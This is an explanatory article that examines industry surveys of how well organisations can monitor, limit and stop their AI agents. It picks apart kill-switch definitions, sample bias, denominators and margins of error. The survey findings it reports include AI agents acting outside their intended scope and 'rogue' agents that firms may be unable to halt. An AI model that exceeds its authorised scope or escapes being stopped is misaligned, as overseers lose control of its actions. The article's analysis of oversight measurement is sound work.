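# How reliable are industry surveys of AI agent oversight and control?

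## What do surveys of AI agent oversight ask, and who runs them?

In surveys of AI agent oversight, managers, mostly in IT and security, report how well their own organisations can monitor, restrain and stop the AI agents they use. These surveys began to multiply in 2025, as companies handed more routine work to agents, and by late 2026 software vendors, consultancies, professional associations and trade publications had published dozens. Many find a gap between the deployment of agents and the security around them. Osterman Research, which conducts such studies itself, notes in *Some thoughts on Salt Security's State of AI and API security report* (2026) that this gap recurs across most of the research it sees.

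The surveys' figures differ much more than their conclusions. In a survey of senior leaders by the accountancy and consulting firm EY and the research firm Oxford Economics, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) puts the figure at 17.5%, but counts only organisations that can *automatically* stop an agent that starts behaving unexpectedly.

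### Watching, limiting and stopping an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal and takes some steps that no person individually orders. Suppose an online shop uses one to handle refunds, and a customer emails that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the email, looks up the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy, refunds £35 through the payment system and replies to the customer. An employee set the goal and chose the tools, but nobody told the agent to open that order or pay that sum. A chatbot that drafted the reply and left the employee to send the money would not be an agent in this sense.

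Oversight means that people or systems monitor what an agent does and assess whether it should continue. In the shop, that might involve a log of every refund, a supervisor who reads a sample of it each afternoon, and an alarm that sounds if refunds suddenly double. A control is a measure that limits, blocks, stops or reverses an agent's actions. The shop could require a person's approval for any refund above £50, or have the payment system refuse a second refund on the same order. A kill switch is a way to shut the agent down on demand. For example, someone could press a button that ends the program, or an engineer could cancel the credentials the agent uses to reach the payment system. Surveys differ on whether a kill switch must be automatic, documented or tested.

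The shop can have any of these without the others. For example, a supervisor may see wrong refunds going out but have no quick way to stop more of them.

Sponsors also differ in what they mean by an agent. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and APIs (interfaces that let programs send each other requests), describes agents as "digital workers" that carry out complex tasks "without human interference". The professional association ISACA (2026) asked about AI systems in general. A survey for the IT consultancy Avanade covered five categories of AI, including chatbots and process automation (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

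### What the questionnaires cover

Most sponsors start by asking whether an organisation knows which agents it runs. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit association for security professionals, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Questions about monitoring tend to concern records. Salt Security asked how long it would take to determine everything a particular agent did yesterday, and 64.5% said they would need hours or days of manual work. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reported that in a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days.

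Questions about limits on agents cover permissions and human approval. Among ISACA's respondents, 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution, and 20% did not know how humans oversee AI decisions at their organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope, and found that 38% of organisations require a person to approve the action, 24% require it to be logged, and only 11% block it automatically.

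Fewer questions cover stopping AI systems, but many of the most widely repeated figures come from them. ISACA asked how quickly the respondent's organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. While 32% thought it could do so within 60 minutes and 7% thought it would take longer, 56% did not know. EMA asked about detection and containment together. Some 32% said they could do both automatically within minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work.

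Consultancies often ask more broadly how mature an organisation's governance of agents is. In Deloitte's survey, 21% of respondents said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature capabilities include clear boundaries on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and audit trails. Many surveys also ask about incidents, and a few ask about retiring agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 21% of respondents had a formal process for doing so.

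### How a survey is made

A sponsor, often a company that sells security or governance products, usually hires a research firm to run the survey, and the two agree on a questionnaire. The firm recruits managers, commonly from a panel of people who have agreed to take surveys. It screens out those who do not fit and asks the rest about 15 to 40 closed questions online. The firm then gives the sponsor the results as percentages, which the sponsor uses to write a report and a press release.

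The Cloud Security Alliance describes one such commission unusually clearly. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents and managing their access, paid for the project and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts. The Alliance ran the survey online in January 2026, collected 418 responses, analyzed and interpreted them itself, and published the results in April. The survey was one of several commissioned in a short period. Strata Identity commissioned the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *Survey finds that enterprises are in time to trust phase* (2026), published in February, and Zenity, a vendor of AI security software, commissioned the one behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), published in April.

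Other companies also hired outside firms to run their surveys. Gravitee used the polling firm Opinion Matters, and Avanade used the research firm Vanson Bourne. Okta, which sells login and authorisation software, reports in *AI agent security is now a priority for enterprise buyers* (2026) on 150 decision-makers whom AlphaSights surveyed in January 2026. Some publishers run their own surveys. ISACA did so, and for *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* (2026), the trade publication VentureBeat ran five parallel surveys in June 2026, with between 101 and 157 respondents each.

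Some surveys include only decision-makers at large organisations. EMA's survey for the security vendor Cequence Security was limited to decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to TechInformed. In a separate US poll, EY surveyed 202 senior AI decision-makers at listed companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue.

In a closed question, the respondent picks from a list. A survey of closed questions can be short. For NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), 160 security leaders answered 12 multiple-choice questions in August and September 2025. Closed answers are quick to count, and analysts can combine them afterwards. EMA's headline finding, that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, combines the 29% that reported a measurable impact with the 36% that had caught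 a near miss before it did material harm.

Some sponsors go further and build an index. For Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), a vendor of secure data-exchange software and the research firm Centiment surveyed 459 professionals. Kiteworks counted how many of 11 security controls each respondent's organisation had, an AI kill switch among them, and rescaled the count:

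score = (controls reported ÷ 11) × 100

The average respondent reported 4.3 controls, which gives a mean score of 39. Kiteworks discloses that it used AI to analyse the data and to help produce the text.

Finally, one dataset can supply several headlines. Mascellino's article on the EMA survey led with the 65% figure. Cequence Security, the survey's sponsor, titled its release *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* and contrasted that confidence with the 33% who enforce tight permissions. EY chose a commercial angle with the title *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026).

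### Five terms for reading the results

A construct is what a researcher wants a question to measure, such as the ability to stop an agent. Validity is how far an answer reflects that construct rather than something else. The shop's manager may say she can stop the refund agent because she once saw an off button in the settings. If nobody has ever pressed it, her answer reflects her belief that the button works, though that belief may be correct.

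An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for payment, rather than being chosen at random. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For example, a researcher might randomly draw 1,000 companies from a national register of those with more than 250 employees, then follow up until most had answered. Commercial surveys seldom attempt this, partly because it is slow and expensive and executives are hard to reach. VentureBeat says that its samples are self-selected and that readers should treat some findings as directional.

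A survey percentage depends on its denominator, the group it is a share of. In the Kiteworks survey, 46% of the organisations that have deployed AI report regularly to the board on AI data governance, and those same organisations make up 30% of the full sample. In Gravitee's release, 47% is the share of agents that nobody actively monitors or secures, while 88% is the share of firms that experienced or suspected an incident.

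### Eleven surveys side by side

The surveys in the table date from late 2025 and 2026. They include an earlier Kiteworks study, which the company summarised in its *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings*, and the security survey from VentureBeat's June series, which VentureBeat reported in *The agent security gap* (2026). A dash means the release, article or summary used for that row gives no wording or definition. The last column lists other details missing from the same material. Full reports, some of which require registration, may fill some of these gaps.

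| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Field dates | Sample size | Who answered | Wording or definition | Headline figure | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, AI Pulse Poll | Training and professional credentials | Not stated; preview in March 2026 | Over 3,400 | Professionals in IT audit, governance, security and privacy | – | 56% do not know how quickly they could halt an AI system | Field dates, recruitment, response rate |
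| Kiteworks, forecast survey | Secure data-exchange software | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 225 | Security, IT and risk leaders, 97% of them at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | – | 60% cannot quickly terminate a misbehaving agent | Recruitment, response rate |
| Kiteworks with Centiment, annual survey | Secure data-exchange software | Second quarter of 2026 | 459 | Security, IT, risk and compliance leaders, mostly at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Kill switch: "formal documented capability to terminate AI agent operations on demand" | 30% have a kill switch; 21% elsewhere in the same report | Response rate |
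| Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, with Opinion Matters | API and agent management software | December 2025 | 750 | Technology chiefs, engineering vice-presidents and platform heads at US and UK firms with 250 or more employees | – | 47% of agents lack active monitoring and security | Response rate |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Token: agent identity security. The Alliance: training and exams | January 2026 | 418 | IT and security professionals | – | 82% discovered unknown agents in the past year | Recruitment, response rate |
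| Deloitte, State of AI in the Enterprise | Consulting and audit | Not stated; report in January 2026 | 3,235 | IT and business leaders with direct involvement in AI programmes, in 24 countries | Examples of mature capabilities only | 21% have mature governance for agents | Field dates, recruitment |
| EY with Oxford Economics, from EconoTimes | Assurance and consulting | Not stated; release on 3 December 2026 | 1,754 | Senior business and government leaders | "Agentic chain of control": monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% have the full chain; 65% could halt an agent or revoke access immediately | Field dates, recruitment |
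| Avanade with Vanson Bourne, from Pogorelec | IT consulting | Not stated; article in November 2026 | 3,600 | Business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | – | 87% need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | Field dates, recruitment |
| VentureBeat, agent security survey | Trade journalism and a conference | June 2026 | 107 | Self-selected respondents at organisations with more than 100 employees | – | 54% have already had a security problem with an agent | Response rate |
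| Salt Security, second half of 2026 | API and agent security software | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Incident question: an action the organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize" | 17.5% can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | Sample size, field dates, respondents' roles |
| EMA for Cequence Security, from Mascellino | Application, API and agent security software | Not stated; article in September 2026 | 202 | IT and security decision-makers at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | – | 65% have seen an agent act outside its scope | Field dates, recruitment |

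Even a survey's sample size can differ between accounts. Gravitee gives its sample as 750, but VentureBeat, in an article that cites Gravitee's report, gives 919. Salt Security disclosed more about its previous edition, *As AI Agents Outpace Security, Most Organizations Face an Unsecured API Surge* (2026), which gives a sample of 327 security professionals and a field period of "early 2026".

### Four ways a figure can mislead

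The surveys' figures differ, perhaps partly because of how the question is worded. "Can you stop an agent?" might refer to a written plan, a button or an automatic cut-off, and organisations that have one may lack the others.

The people who join a panel and pass the screening may work at organisations unlike the rest, which would bias the results however large the sample is.

The sponsor helps decide the questions and which result goes in the headline, and may sell a solution to the problem the survey finds.

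Finally, respondents' answers can be wrong. A manager may not know what controls exist, or may report better ones than a check would find, which is called self-report inflation. The remedy is verification, which means checking a reported control against documents, logs, a test or an outside assessment. Kiteworks labels all its findings as self-reported. Pogorelec similarly cautions that managers in the Avanade survey were describing their own teams, so the figures reflect what those managers believe is running.

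## What does it mean to say that an organisation can stop an agent?

Suppose a researcher asks the manager of the online shop whether her company can intervene if its refund agent misbehaves. She might answer yes because the staff handbook has a page about it, or because she once watched an engineer switch the agent off in under a minute. The results will show the same "yes" either way. Much of the difference between published figures probably comes from this ambiguity.

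### Seven conditions

"Can intervene" may hide at least seven conditions.

The shop may have a written procedure for staff to follow when the agent goes wrong. This is worth having, but staff can't use it to stop the agent if the instruction is "disable the agent" and nobody has built a way to do that.

So the shop also needs a technical way to stop the agent, and there are several. *The 35% Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026) distinguishes between revoking an agent's credentials, ending its current session and removing it from the system. An agent may finish its current task after an engineer revokes its credentials. Ending its session may not stop other agents it started, which can keep working because they still have their own access.

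To stop an agent, somebody must have the authority to use the technical means. An engineer on call overnight may know how to halt all refunds but not have permission to do it. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that this authority has to exist before an incident because there is no time to arrange it during one.

An organisation may also be able to stop some of its agents but not others. The shop's off switch may work on the refund agent but not on the one that a marketing employee set up last month. EMA found that nearly 46% of organisations were scaling agents across departments, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. TechInformed reports that 47% lacked an automated, central inventory of their agents, in what appears to be the same survey. Even if those organisations can stop every agent they know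 of, they may have others that they can't stop.

To say it can stop an agent, an organisation must also have tested the stop successfully. Kiteworks calls an untested kill switch an assumption rather than a control. Sumeet Chabria, who runs the consultancy Thoughtlinks, takes the same view in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. He adds that a bank should decide in advance what triggers the switch and what takes over afterwards. A test can also reveal damage caused by the stop itself. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the US bank regulator FDIC, warns in the same article that removing an AI system from payments or fraud screening without a fallback is itself an operational incident. He recommends that banks slow or constrain a system first and shut it down only as a last resort.

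The organisation must also stop the agent before it does harm, and how quickly it must act depends on what the agent can do. Meghji gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that accidentally reactivated a dormant program in August 2012. The program, which was ordinary software and not an AI agent, made millions of mistaken trades and lost the firm $440 million within 45 minutes. The shop's refund agent would need far longer to do comparable damage, particularly if the payment system refuses large refunds.

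Finally, the organisation may have stopped an agent in a real incident, when the agent misbehaved without warning and a person or an automated system noticed and intervened. This is the most direct evidence, but only organisations that have had such an incident can provide it, and a single success may have been an easy case.

An organisation can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A quick-thinking engineer can stop a runaway agent at a company with no written procedure, and a company with an excellent procedure can still fail to stop one.

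### Why the share falls as conditions accumulate

Take a fixed group of organisations and count those that meet one condition. Now require a second condition as well. The new count cannot be higher, because every organisation in it was already in the old one:

share meeting A and B ≤ share meeting A

Each condition added to the definition of being able to stop an agent lowers the share of respondents who meet it, unless everyone who meets the earlier conditions also meets the new one.

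Of 100 hypothetical online shops, 70 have a written procedure for stopping an agent. Fifty of those also have a technical means of doing so, and 35 of the 50 always have someone on duty with the authority to use it. In 15 of the 35, the arrangement covers every agent, and eight of those 15 have tested it successfully. A survey sponsor could truthfully report that 70% of the shops can stop an agent, or that 8% can, so readers need to know which conditions a figure includes to interpret it.

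Separate percentages for two conditions aren't enough to work out how many organisations meet both. If *a* per cent meet one and *b* per cent meet the other, the share that meets both is at least *a* + *b* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. EconoTimes reports that 52% of respondents in EY's survey had real-time oversight of most or all agents, besides the 65% who could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. The share with both could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 52%. EY published one combined figure, the 6% with monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

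A stricter criterion can be relied on to give a lower percentage only when both percentages are shares of the same group. In EY's survey, 6% of the 1,754 respondents, or about 105 organisations, had the full set of capabilities. EY also asked organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action whether they had prevented every such action from taking effect. Among those with the full set of capabilities, 77% said yes. Preventing every incorrect action sounds harder than having the capabilities. The 77% is still far higher than the 6% because it is a share of only those organisations, among the 105 or so, that had seen an incorrect action.

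### Which conditions the published questions cover

In ISACA (2026), 32% of respondents said they could halt an AI system within 60 minutes. That answer implies that they have a technical means of halting it and a limit on how long this takes, but not that they have tested it. An hour may also be too long. An organisation that took 45 minutes to halt an AI system, as Knight Capital did with its trading software, could still give the same answer as the 32%.

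Salt Security's (2026) 17.5% counts only organisations that can stop an agent automatically. Most of the others can intervene only by hand or by taking the whole application down, but many of them could presumably have told EY, truthfully, that they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. So EY's 65% and Salt Security's 17.5% may both be roughly right.

EY's own 65% and 6% differ for another reason. Unlike the 65%, the 6% counts only organisations that have all three of a set of capabilities across most or all of their agents, and none of the three is simply the ability to halt an agent. The other 94% may still include many organisations that can stop an agent.

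Two widely repeated figures do not directly measure any of the seven conditions. One comes from WRITER, which sells a platform for building AI agents and surveyed 1,200 executives between December 2025 and January 2026. In its press release, WRITER (2026) reports that 35% "aren't very confident" they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent that was causing financial or reputational damage. This figure measures executives' confidence, and it is ambiguous because "aren't very confident" might include people who are fairly confident. WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that 35% of executives "couldn't immediately" pull the plug. WRITER's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026), the download page for the survey, instead reports that 23% of executives "can't stop a rogue agent". WRITER may have counted different answers to one question, or the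 23% may come from another question.

By late May, Wondrasek had turned the 35% figure into a still stronger claim, that 35% of organisations cannot shut down a rogue agent once they have deployed it. Wondrasek treated the 60% without a kill switch in Kiteworks' first survey as corroboration, but the two figures are far apart and the sponsors asked about different things.

The other figure comes from the *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), for which the information and software company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Respondents chose one of four areas. Regulatory reporting of AI failures drew 37.83% and kill-switch protocols 34.35%, for a total of 72%. The rest chose customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks.

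To answer this kind of question, a bank compares its own four areas and names the weakest. A bank with excellent kill switches would still name them if its other three areas were even better, and a bank with no kill switch might name regulatory reporting because that worries it more. The share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be higher or lower than 34%. The percentages would also stay the same if every bank improved equally in all four areas.

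In its press release, however, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34.35% as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker then combined both answers and wrote in its headline that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting, although its article gives the question and the split correctly. Corporate Compliance Insights kept to the question and wrote that about 72% named one area or the other.

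The table sorts these questions by the conditions in their wording, along with two from Kiteworks' 2026 survey.

| Question | Result | Conditions in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA: time needed to halt an AI system | 32% within 60 minutes, 7% longer, 56% don't know | Technical means, with a time |
| Salt Security: automatic stop in production | 17.5% can | Technical means that needs no person |
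| EY, from EconoTimes: halt an agent or revoke access | 65% can, immediately | Technical means, with a time |
| EY, from EconoTimes: monitoring, detection and recovery | 6% have all three | Coverage of most or all agents |
| EY, from EconoTimes: prevented every incorrect action | 77% with the full set, 62% without | Action before harm, in real events |
| EMA, from TechInformed: detect and contain out-of-scope actions | 32% automatically, within minutes | Technical means, with detection and a time |
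| WRITER: confidence about pulling the plug | 35% not very confident | None directly |
| Wolters Kluwer: least prepared area | 34% name kill-switch protocols | None directly |
| Kiteworks: kill switch | 30% have one | Written procedure and technical means |
| Kiteworks: testing | 23% of those with AI in production have never tested | Test |

None of these questions covers the authority to stop an agent, and none requires that an organisation be able to stop every agent. EY's question about incorrect actions comes closest to testing whether a stop worked in practice. But 62% of organisations without the full set of capabilities said they had prevented every incorrect action. Either many of them can manage without the full set, or they missed some incorrect actions.

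### What "don't know" can mean

The 56% of ISACA's respondents who did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system may include some whose organisations could halt one. A colleague may know the answer, or the organisation may have a way to halt its systems but never have timed it. It may also run many AI systems, some of which it could stop in a minute and others in a day. Other respondents' organisations may have no way to stop their systems.

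The share of respondents who could halt a system within an hour depends on how the "don't know" answers are treated. It is 32% if none of the people who gave that answer could do it, and 88% if all of them could. An analyst who drops those answers, as people often do, gets 82%, because 39% of respondents gave a time and 32% said they could do it within an hour. All three figures assume that the other answers are accurate.

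In the full poll, ISACA (2026) reports that 39% of respondents do not know whether their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Even if all of them are among the 56% who do not know how long a halt would take, that leaves 17% who know whether a process exists but not how long it would take to halt a system. We would expect this if organisations had written procedures but never rehearsed them, though some of the 17% may know that there is no process. Only 20% did not know the answer to the broader question of how humans oversee AI decisions, so uncertainty seems to grow as the questions become more specific.

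ISACA's results also depend on whom it asked. A privacy officer, for example, has little reason to know how long it takes to cancel an agent's credentials. Kiteworks asked a much more basic question, and 49% of its respondents could not say, without consulting a colleague, which platform collects their organisation's security logs. Some of these mostly large organisations may have no such platform, but it seems unlikely that half of them lack one.

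A "don't know" answer is most informative when it comes from the person who would have to stop the agent. An on-call engineer who does not know how to stop it will lose time finding out, even if the handbook explains how. ISACA's releases do not break the 56% down by role, so the figure is better evidence of uncertainty among professionals than of missing controls.

When a survey offers no "don't know" option, people who are unsure must guess. EconoTimes reports EY's 65% figure but doesn't give a share for "don't know". If EY's questionnaire left that option out, some of the 65% may be people who would have chosen "don't know" in ISACA's survey.

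### Two Kiteworks surveys, two quarters apart

Comparing two Kiteworks surveys is the best way to see how much wording matters, because both asked similar kinds of professionals about controls with similar names. The *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) covers the first survey, of 225 people, and its successor covers the second, of 459.

| Control | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 | How the description changed |
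|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | 40% | 30%, and 21% elsewhere in the report | From being able to terminate a misbehaving agent quickly to a "formal documented capability" to terminate agents on demand |
| Human review | 59% | 30% | From an undefined "human-in-the-loop" to review of high-risk AI actions, or before access to high-risk data |
| Purpose binding, which restricts agents to authorised tasks and data | 37% | 26% | Little change |
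| Audit trails | 67% | 33% | From "evidence-quality" to "tamper-evident" |

Every figure fell between the two surveys, although Kiteworks had expected increases. In late 2025, 40% of organisations had a kill switch and another 34% planned to add one. Kiteworks calculated that if 70% of those plans were carried out, about 64% of organisations would have one by the end of 2026 (40 + 0.7 × 34). When the second survey found that only 30% had one, Kiteworks concluded that the gap had widened.

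Chance alone does not convincingly explain the drops between the two surveys. If both had used simple random samples, the 95% margin of error on each difference would be about 8 percentage points. The kill-switch figure fell by 10 points and the human-review figure by 29. However, that margin covers only random variation, not changes in wording or differences between the people who took part in each survey.

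It is hard to believe that the fall in audit trails was real. Half the organisations that kept them would have had to stop within about six months, when they had good reason to keep more records of their AI systems. A real fall in kill switches is easier to imagine. A company that extends AI to new systems may discover that its old off switch does not work on them, and its manager may honestly change her answer from yes to no. A real fall is most plausible for human review, since approvals are slow and a company can drop them by changing a setting. Some of the 29-point fall may well reflect that. But the earlier survey let each respondent decide what "human-in-the-loop" meant, while the later one tied it to high-risk actions or data, and that change alone could account for a large drop.

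The change undermines the main argument of the first report, which was that organisations had invested in watching their agents but not in stopping them. Kiteworks based this on a gap of 15 to 20 points between controls such as human review and controls such as kill switches. In the second survey, human review and kill switches are both at 30%, so there is no gap between these two. Either many companies abandoned human review, or a loosely worded question inflated the gap in the first survey. The second explanation requires fewer companies to have changed what they do.

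The 2026 report also gives a lower figure for kill switches, 21%, and describes the other 79% as having no automated mechanism to terminate a misbehaving agent. According to a measurement note, the survey measured automated session termination separately from the documented capability behind the 30%. The 21% are probably the organisations that can terminate an agent automatically, although Kiteworks never says so outright. It compares both figures with the 40% from 2025, so the fall is 10 points in one passage and 19 in another.

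Among organisations with AI in production, 23% have never tested their ability to terminate an agent. The other 77% cannot all have done so, because far fewer than 77% have a kill switch. If "AI in production" means the 64% that have deployed AI, that 23% is about 15% of all respondents. If all those that have never tested have a kill switch, and every other organisation with one has tested it, then 15% of respondents have a documented and tested kill switch, half the headline figure. If none of those that have never tested has a kill switch, the share could be as high as 30%. The share would be lower if some organisations with a kill switch did not know whether anyone had tested it.

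In the 2026 survey, 33% of respondents said they forward their AI access logs to a central platform, but only 29% said they generate such logs. An organisation cannot forward a log it does not have, so at least 4% of respondents, or about 18 people, gave answers that conflict under any definition. Kiteworks acknowledges this, suggests that some people answered according to policy or intention, and advises readers to treat both figures as upper limits. The same could easily have happened with kill switches, where a manager might say yes because company policy requires one.

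### A share of whom?

The 30% is a share of all 459 respondents, but only 64% of them have deployed AI. An organisation with no AI has nothing to switch off, so it makes sense to ask about the deployers alone:

- 30% of 459 is about 138 organisations with a kill switch.
- 64% of 459 is about 294 organisations that have deployed AI.
- 138 ÷ 294 is about 47%.

The share of organisations with a kill switch rises from 30% to 47% if we count only those that have deployed AI, provided that only deployers have one. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, since a company could document how it would terminate agents before it deploys any. If 20 of the 138 organisations with a kill switch had done so, the share among deployers would be 118 out of 294, or 40%.

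The new denominator can reverse the trend. Only 4% of respondents in the 2025 survey reported no AI use, so leaving them out raises that year's kill-switch figure from 40% to about 42%. The share then rises to 47% in 2026. With the 21% figure instead, the 2026 share among deployers is about 33%, and the trend is downward again. These comparisons are inexact because "using" AI in one survey may not mean the same as "deploying" it in the other, but they show that Kiteworks' data do not establish whether kill switches became rarer or more common.

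The choice of denominator does not quite explain the difference between the 30% and 21% figures in the 2026 report. If 30% were a share of deployers, it would be about 19% of all respondents, not 21%.

Even 47% may be the wrong share for someone interested in agents. Kiteworks counts chatbots, internal assistants and code generation as AI deployments, so some of the 294 organisations may run no agents. It would be most useful to know the share among organisations that run agents, but Kiteworks does not report how many do.

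### Human in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" causes the same trouble as "kill switch", and perhaps more, because it sounds self-explanatory. In the shop, it could mean that a supervisor approves each refund before the money leaves, approves only refunds above £50, or reads a sample of refunds at the end of the day, after the money has gone.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey separated some of these arrangements. It found that 24% rely on a human in the loop for most tasks, while 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and require human review for higher-risk actions. Another 13% run their agents fully autonomously. A sponsor could quote the 24% to show that human oversight is rare, or add the first two groups and quote 77% to show that it is common.

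ISACA's results also depend on what counts as control. Staff approve most AI actions beforehand at 36% of organisations, and only these organisations have a control that can block most actions before they happen. The figure rises to 62% if it includes the 26% whose staff review selected decisions afterwards, and to 73% if it also includes the 11% whose staff step in only when something alerts them. Differences in definition this large could explain why Kiteworks reported 59% in 2025, without defining the term, and 30% in 2026, using a narrower definition.

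The denominator matters for human review too, but changing it does not reverse the trend as it did for kill switches. If only deployers have human review, the 30% in 2026 becomes 47% of deployers, compared with about 61% of AI users in 2025. The fall is then 14 points instead of 29.

A company may also have people approve one agent's work but let another run alone. According to EconoTimes, 85% of the companies using agentic AI in EY's US poll said some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement. Many of them could still have answered yes to a general question about having a human in the loop.

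A reviewer may also be present without being an effective check. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 34% of bankers named automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to defer to a system's output, as the greatest human risk to AI safety at their institution. A supervisor who approves 400 refunds an afternoon and never refuses one is in the loop by any of these definitions. To judge whether she is an effective check, a researcher would need to know how many bad refunds reached her and how many of those she refused.

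## Whom do the respondents represent?

Even with perfectly worded questions, a survey directly describes only the people who answered it. EMA's survey for Cequence Security had 202 respondents, but the headline of Mascellino's article gives the result as a share of "enterprises". Anyone who repeats that headline assumes that those 202 managers resemble the many thousands who were not surveyed.

### From all organisations to one manager

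Ideally, a researcher would draw names at random from a list of every organisation that runs AI agents, but no such list exists. Company registers record a firm's size and industry but not its software, and many firms could not supply the information themselves because they have no reliable inventory of their agents. A researcher could instead contact organisations of every kind and ask whether they run agents, but commercial surveys mostly start with people who are easy to reach.

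Gravitee surveyed 500 senior technology managers at large firms in the US and 250 in the UK. A hospital in Germany could not have taken part, nor could the online shop with the refund agent unless it was very large. Some respondents were heads of API management, who run the connections through which agents reach company data, so they probably come across more agents than most managers do.

Screening narrows the group further. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior US managers between April and June 2026, all from organisations that were at least piloting agents. That makes sense for questions about running agents, but it means the answers describe only adopters. Deloitte reports that 43% of these leaders expect agents to significantly disrupt jobs at their organisations within about 18 months. That figure excludes leaders who have avoided agents, perhaps because they expect little from them.

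Finally, one person answers for a whole company. The UK government chooses that person with unusual care in its annual survey of cyber security. For the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), interviewers from the research firm Ipsos rang each company's UK head office and asked for the senior person with most responsibility for cyber security. Even so, 18% of business respondents did not know whether their company adhered to any of three common security standards, which is a much easier question than whether a company can stop all its AI agents.

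Gravitee's 750 respondents are also individuals, and its method note doesn't rule out two from the same firm.

### What a margin of error covers

Suppose a researcher draws *n* organisations at random and a share *p* of them answer yes. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If the researcher repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the results would differ from the true share by no more than the margin of error. DSIT's sample of 2,112 businesses has a margin of 2.6 percentage points for a result of 50%. This calculation uses an effective sample of 1,376 because Ipsos oversampled some kinds of business and then weighted the answers to correct for it. For EMA's result of 65% among 202 respondents, the same formula gives 6.6 points.

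The margin-of-error formula accounts for chance differences between random samples, but not for bias from who joined the panel, who passed the screening or who ignored the invitation. If EMA's respondents were not a random sample, the margin of 6.6 points does not apply to its survey.

A larger sample doesn't correct for an unrepresentative panel. Suppose 40% of all firms with agents have tested a way to stop them, but the panel is made up of security enthusiasts, and 60% of their firms have done so. A survey of 100 panel members will give a result of around 60%, with a margin of about 10 points. A survey of 10,000 will also give around 60%, but with a margin of 1 point, so it will look far more trustworthy while being just as wrong. The American magazine Literary Digest had this problem in 1936, when it collected more than two million postal ballots and forecast that Alf Landon would beat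 Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to win 46 of the 48 states.

Surveys can also be biased when some people are keener to answer than others. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) considers a crime survey to which 50% of victims respond but only 10% of everyone else. If a survey about agents had the same response rates, and 60% of firms had experienced an incident, 30 affected firms would respond for every 4 unaffected ones, and the survey would report an incident rate of 88%. Gravitee reported the same figure for firms that had experienced or suspected an incident. There is no evidence that its respondents were skewed this badly, but readers couldn't tell from its published method if they were.

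Random selection doesn't remove this problem either. Ipsos, which ran the survey for DSIT, rang each business at least seven times unless it got an answer sooner, but only 7% completed an interview, or 13% after an adjustment for unusable and ineligible records. The adjusted rate was 27% in the last survey before the pandemic. DSIT acknowledges that organisations with serious incidents may be less willing to take part. Readers can at least see the problem, because DSIT publishes how many businesses refused (5,498) and how many Ipsos could not reach (11,080), whereas most of the commercial surveys publish no response rate.

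### Three million agents

Gravitee's best-known claim is that large US and UK firms run more than three million AI agents. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) gives the calculation behind it. Respondents reported a mean of 36.9 agents per firm, and government estimates put the number of firms with at least 250 employees at 77,000 in the US and 8,250 in the UK:

36.9 × 85,250 ≈ 3.15 million

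The 750 respondents reported an average of 36.9 agents each, which implies about 27,700 in total. Each reported agent adds about 114 to the national total, so any agent that doesn't exist or was counted twice inflates that total by about 114.

If five of the 750 respondents reported 2,000 agents each, their answers would add 13.3 to the mean (10,000 ÷ 750) and more than 1.1 million agents to the total. Those five answers would account for over a third of the estimate. The table shows this and other hypothetical changes.

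| Hypothetical change | Approximate effect on the 3.15 million |
|---|---|
| Five respondents report 2,000 agents each instead of none | +1.14 million |
| One respondent types 2,000 instead of 200 | +205,000 |
| US firms average 25 agents and UK firms 60 | −700,000 |
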